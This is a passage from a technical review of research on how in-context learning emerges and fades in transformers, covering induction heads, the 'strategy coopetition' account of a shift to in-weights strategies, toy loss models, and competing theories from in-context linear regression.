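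These samples were spread evenly through training, not clustered around the phase change. Influential samples from earlier or later periods also worked when substituted during the phase change, and induction heads continued to develop when the team ignored 95 per cent of the samples in that period. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads form as training signal accumulates steadily, and that repetitive samples speed this up. This fits Singh's toy model, where steady training produces a sudden drop in loss because its parts are multiplied together. But Chen and colleagues did not examine the three subcircuits, so their study does not show that the interaction between them causes the phase change in language models.

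In the same interventions, slowing the induction heads lowered the models' ICL scores and strengthening them raised the scores, which suggests a causal link. But the score was a version of a measure from Anthropic's 2022 work that compares the loss late in a text with the loss near the beginning. Text is so repetitive that this measure may mostly reflect copying.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by training billion-parameter models with less incentive to copy. They left a token out of the loss whenever the model could have predicted it by finding an earlier occurrence of the same token pair, which excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens. After 5,000 steps, the altered model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for an ordinary model. Leaving out an equal number of random tokens barely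 affected copying.

The team then gave both models tasks whose answers they could not copy from a matching example. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask for the capital of Egypt. Across 34 such tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary one 20.6 per cent. When the team excluded prompts that happened to include the right answer in another example, the altered model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary one 15.1 per cent. Both models acquired this ability at about the same time, even though the altered one never went through the usual phase change.

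The 2022 measure, by contrast, rose suddenly in the ordinary model and worsened in the altered one. On tokens that copying could not predict, the jump disappeared and the two models scored about the same. Singh's 2024 account may therefore explain why copying begins suddenly without explaining how other kinds of ICL develop.

The altered model could still copy to some extent, however. One of its 128 heads showed a strong induction pattern, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, so this remaining copying might have helped the other abilities develop. Accuracy was also low on many of the tasks. Şahin and colleagues saw similar trends in a model with 2.8 billion weights, but more complex kinds of ICL that appear only in larger models could depend on induction heads in ways these tests would not detect.

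## 2025 and 2026: why in-context learning appears and why it fades

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, which Singh's team presented at the ICML conference in July 2025, explains why ICL appears at all if training eventually replaces it with another strategy. The team studied a network small enough to analyze in detail. They found that ICL and its replacement share the network's second layer but need the first layer to do different things. Sharing the second layer helps ICL emerge, and the conflict over the first layer later removes it.

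The network has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLP layers, like the one in the 2024 study. The task is the one from 2023 with the context shortened to two pairs. The team used 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each.

### The strategy that replaces ICL

Two extra tests from 2023 became main measures. The CIWL evaluator supplies the right label beside the wrong character, and the Flip evaluator swaps two familiar labels. In the table, X, Y, P and R have the labels 23, 24, 61 and 7 during training, and the query is always X.

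| Sequence | Context | Answer by ICL | Answer by CIWL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | X 23, Y 24 | 23 | 23 |
| ICL evaluator | X 0, Y 1 | 0 | A guess |
| CIWL evaluator | P 23, R 7 | A guess | 23 |
| Flip evaluator | X 24, Y 23 | 24 | 23 |
| IWL evaluator | P 61, R 7 | No match to copy | Right label missing |

On the ICL, CIWL and Flip evaluators, the team compared only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so chance accuracy is 50 per cent.

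ICL emerged early, and for a while the network followed the flipped labels more than half the time. Between about 3 and 20 million training sequences, it could use either strategy but increasingly used CIWL. By the end of training, it almost always ignored the flipped labels and scored 98.7 per cent on the CIWL evaluator.

Pure IWL hardly developed. Even in a run 16 times as long, accuracy on the IWL evaluator was only 0.08 per cent, compared with 0.008 per cent for guessing among all the labels. During training the right label is always in the context, so the network gains little from learning to produce it without the context. The competition that the team described in 2023 as between ICL and IWL is therefore between ICL and CIWL.

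### How the network switches strategy

Under CIWL, the second-layer heads attend to the correct label and copy it, as in the induction circuit, but they do so regardless of which character is next to it.

The change happens in the first layer, where heads at the label's position that used to attend to the preceding character now attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues believe, but could not check directly, that these heads learn to translate each label into a typical image of its character. The position of 23 would then contain something resembling X, which the second layer could match with the query as before.

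The evidence that the second layer stays the same comes from swapping weights between checkpoints of one run. The team gave every checkpoint the second layer and output weights from the end of training. Checkpoints from after the initial plateau behaved almost as they had before the swap, so early ones still showed ICL even though their second layer came from a network that had lost it. When the team gave later checkpoints the first layer of an earlier one, the later checkpoints behaved as the earlier one had.

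A one-layer network learned CIWL just as well as the two-layer network, but never developed ICL. In the two-layer network, however, CIWL depended heavily on the first layer. When the team removed the first layer's contribution to what the second-layer heads search through, accuracy on the CIWL evaluator fell to 57.5 per cent. Removing its contribution to what they copy had a similar effect. This dependence is easier to understand if CIWL and ICL use the same second-layer machinery.

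On ordinary training sequences, both strategies make the second-layer heads attend to the same label. A researcher looking only at these sequences would see working "induction heads" before and after the switch. On flipped sequences, the heads' attention moves from one label to the other.

These heads are also harder to study separately than those in the 2024 network, whose contributions were additive. Eight heads have to store associations for 12,800 characters, and the team suspect that each association is spread over several heads. Making one head's attention more selective improved accuracy when only that head was active, but often reduced it when all eight were.

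### How CIWL helps ICL emerge

To find out whether sharing the second layer helps ICL, the team trained a network on sequences that only ICL can solve. They assigned labels at random in each sequence, as in 2024, but kept the 12,800 characters and 20 drawings. The network got stuck guessing between the two labels in the context. ICL was slow to develop, although it had emerged quickly on the ordinary data, which can be solved without it.

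The team then repeated the training with the second layer and output weights clamped to those of a network that had already switched to CIWL. ICL now emerged quickly. However, that network had gone through an ICL phase, which might have left something useful for ICL in its second layer.

They therefore took second-layer weights from a run in which ICL was impossible because the query's character never appeared in the context. Weights from very early or late in this run did not help, but those from between 9.8 and 31.5 million sequences did, so learning CIWL alone can produce a second layer that ICL can use. The later weights are probably too specialised.

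CIWL can also keep ICL from appearing. When the team took early checkpoints from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on ordinary data, ICL emerged and then faded. When they started from later checkpoints, where CIWL had fully formed, ICL never emerged.

Singh and colleagues conclude that ICL appears only when it reduces the loss, lies close to the path the network takes towards CIWL, and develops faster than CIWL. They call this mixture of cooperation and competition "strategy coopetition". The last condition may explain why ICL needed so many characters in the 2022 experiments. With only 1,600 characters and five drawings of each, the new network never developed ICL, perhaps because CIWL formed too quickly.

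The team also ruled out two simpler explanations:

- **ICL might be a necessary step towards CIWL.** They prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training. ICL never appeared, but CIWL developed much as usual.
- **ICL might be an accident of the starting weights.** They identified the three first-layer heads that supported ICL in their main run, then retrained from the same starting weights with those heads switched off. ICL emerged slightly later, using other heads.

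### A toy model of two strategies

The team summarised these interactions by extending the three-vector model from 2024. The vectors b and c stand for the shared second layer. The vectors a and d stand for what the first layer must do for ICL and for CIWL, and asterisks mark the true values. Training minimises

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ₁) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖².

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖ ‖² means adding up the squares of the results. In words, the loss is

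(ICL error + μ₁) × (CIWL error) + competition.

The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task. The constant μ₁ makes ICL slightly worse in the long run, since some loss remains even when the ICL error is zero. The competition term, with strength α, penalises the network for having both a and d, so one has to shrink to zero. To make CIWL slower to learn, the team gave d 160 entries and the other vectors 20 each.

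A simplified example, which is not in the paper, shows why ICL fades. Suppose that the network has already learned b and c, and that a and d are single numbers with true values of 1. The loss becomes

((1 − a)² + μ₁)(1 − d)² + αa²d².

The team's simulation uses 0.1 for both μ₁ and α. With these values, when the network has learned only ICL, a is 1, d is 0 and the loss is 0.1. Raising d to 0.1 cuts the loss to 0.082, so training starts to build CIWL. As d grows, the competition term pushes a down until a is 0, d is 1 and the loss is zero.

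If μ₁ is 0, the loss is already zero when the network has learned only ICL. Raising d would increase the loss, so ICL persists. CIWL would be an equally good solution, but the network learns ICL first. The team's simulations with μ₁ = 0 gave the same result.

The full model also unexpectedly predicted that CIWL would get slightly worse for a moment as ICL neared completion. The team found a similar bump in the real network's loss, which they do not fully understand. The model's main weakness as an explanation is that the team assumed CIWL's long-run advantage and put it in through μ₁.

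### Making ICL last

The team guessed that this advantage arises because ICL has the harder matching task. ICL has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, which varies from sequence to sequence, while CIWL matches the query with a label that never changes. To test this, they made the matching drawing in the context identical to the query. They still used 20 drawings per character across training, so the CIWL task was as hard as before.

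ICL then persisted in the small network, which ended up following the flipped labels almost every time. When the team repeated the test with identical drawings in the 12-layer network from 2023, ICL showed no sign of declining. But ICL fades much more slowly in this network, and it had not completely faded even in the comparison run with ordinary data. The larger test therefore supports the prediction but does not show that ICL would last indefinitely.

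In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) also found that exact copies of the query made ICL stronger and less transient. A single copy in the context was enough for ICL to emerge. On three sets of more complex images, such as photographs of objects and textures, repeating the query's class did not produce ICL unless the images were exact copies.

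Bratulić and colleagues argue that exact copies help ICL get started by making matching easy. The previous-token head becomes useful sooner, and the two parts no longer delay each other. They suggest that this helps explain why ICL is stable in language models, since text repeats tokens exactly. That is plausible, but their training experiments used images and recordings of brain activity.

ICL emerged in Singh's small network only when the network learned its own encoding of each position in the sequence. It did not emerge with two standard alternatives, including the rotary encoding used in the 2024 study, although larger networks are less sensitive to this choice. Adding MLP layers made little difference in the main setting. But with five drawings per character instead of 20, ICL faded and later came back, so the team avoided claims about the final behavior of such networks.

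Singh and colleagues draw four lessons for people who want to understand model behaviour:

1. Models often learn surprising strategies, even for simple tasks.
2. Their strategies can change during training, even if they look stable at a given moment.
3. A strategy that dominates later can affect how an earlier one develops, which the team call "backwards hysteresis".
4. Alternative strategies can help each other as well as compete.

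The third does not involve anything acting backwards in time. CIWL's second-layer machinery is already forming while ICL appears.

### Other explanations of transience

Bryan Chan and co-workers' theory is mainly about the long-run advantage that Singh's team assumed. They analysed an idealised model with two separate predictors, one that answers from its weights and one that answers from the context. The model learns which to rely on for each input. The first predictor's avoidable error on an input shrinks roughly in proportion to log(N)/N, where N is the number of times the input has appeared in training. The second predictor's error cannot fall below a certain level if the context contains irrelevant labels. ICL therefore does better on a rare class at first, but IWL eventually overtakes it as examples of that class accumulate.

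In their experiments with Omniglot characters, the network answered from its weights almost immediately for 20 common characters. For the 1,603 rare ones, it used ICL first and lost it later. Contrary to the theory, the network still lost ICL with very noisy images, even though IWL never became more accurate.

This theory applies to data on which stored answers eventually work better than ICL, for instance because the context is sometimes unhelpful. It does not settle Singh's case, where both strategies could in principle be perfect. When Bryan Chan's group tested that case, ICL weakened on characters but did not disappear, and it persisted on a simpler task with a single pair in the context. The group notes that its theory would also predict transience in Singh's networks if imperfect attention left ICL with slightly more error than stored answers. The results with identical drawings fit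 this idea, since ICL did not decline when matching was easier.

Researchers also disagree about whether the strategies share parts. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Nallamala (2025) treat the circuits for memorising and generalising as largely independent. They use how fast each circuit learns to explain which one wins and why ICL can be transient. Singh's team also describe a race between strategies, but their weight swaps are direct evidence that the strategies share parts, so independence is at best an approximation for their network.

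Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, studied a case where the model memorises first. They proved that fully formed IWL reduces the training signal for ICL to the fraction of the data for which the stored answers are wrong. If 10 per cent of queries are too rare to memorise and the usual answer is wrong for a fifth of the rest, ICL receives 28 per cent of its normal signal. In Singh's data the stored answer is always right, so by the same reasoning ICL would receive almost no signal. This agrees with the finding that ICL does not emerge after CIWL has fully formed. But the theorem covers only how ICL emerges, so it does not explain why ICL later fades.

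Several other accounts come from a task called in-context linear regression. Each prompt contains inputs paired with numbers that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model must predict the number for one more input. Because the training rules come from a fixed, finite set, a model can either work out the rule from the examples, which also works for new rules, or memorise the training rules and pick the one that fits best. Memorising works better on the training data because it uses knowledge of which rules are possible.

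Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that with a moderate number of rules, transformers first learn the general method and then specialise. They explain this as a changing trade-off that favours a simpler solution early in training and a more complex one with lower loss later, and support the explanation with measurements of the models' complexity. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* gives a similar explanation and applies it to several kinds of task.

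Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, go further and describe ICL on this task as an unfinished version of memorising. They studied kernel machines, simpler models that combine a fixed set of features and cannot form circuits. As the amount of data grows, these models learn the memorising solution piece by piece, from simple terms to complex ones. The models first learn the average of the training rules, then the next important terms, which let them estimate almost any rule from its examples, and then still more complex terms, which pull their estimates towards the rules they have seen. Error on the training rules falls throughout, while error on new rules falls and then rises, so ICL can be transient without any competition between circuits.

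The theory also predicts that transformers, which do form circuits, memorise by using fine statistical details of the set of training rules. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on sets of 256 rules and removed one such detail, a measure of how often extreme values occur. The transformers then kept handling new rules well until training ended. When Turnbull and Simon reduced the detail without removing it, the transformers began memorising later than usual. The number of rules was the same each time, so a small number of training tasks does not by itself determine when a model memorises.

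This evidence is strong for linear regression, where memorising is the better solution on the training data. It applies less clearly to the character task, where copying can already solve every training sequence. The theory also does not rule out Singh's mechanism, since a network that does form circuits could still lose ICL through the first-layer switch. Turnbull and Simon expect ICL to be an incomplete form of memorising in other settings too, but they leave nonlinear tasks and natural language to future work.
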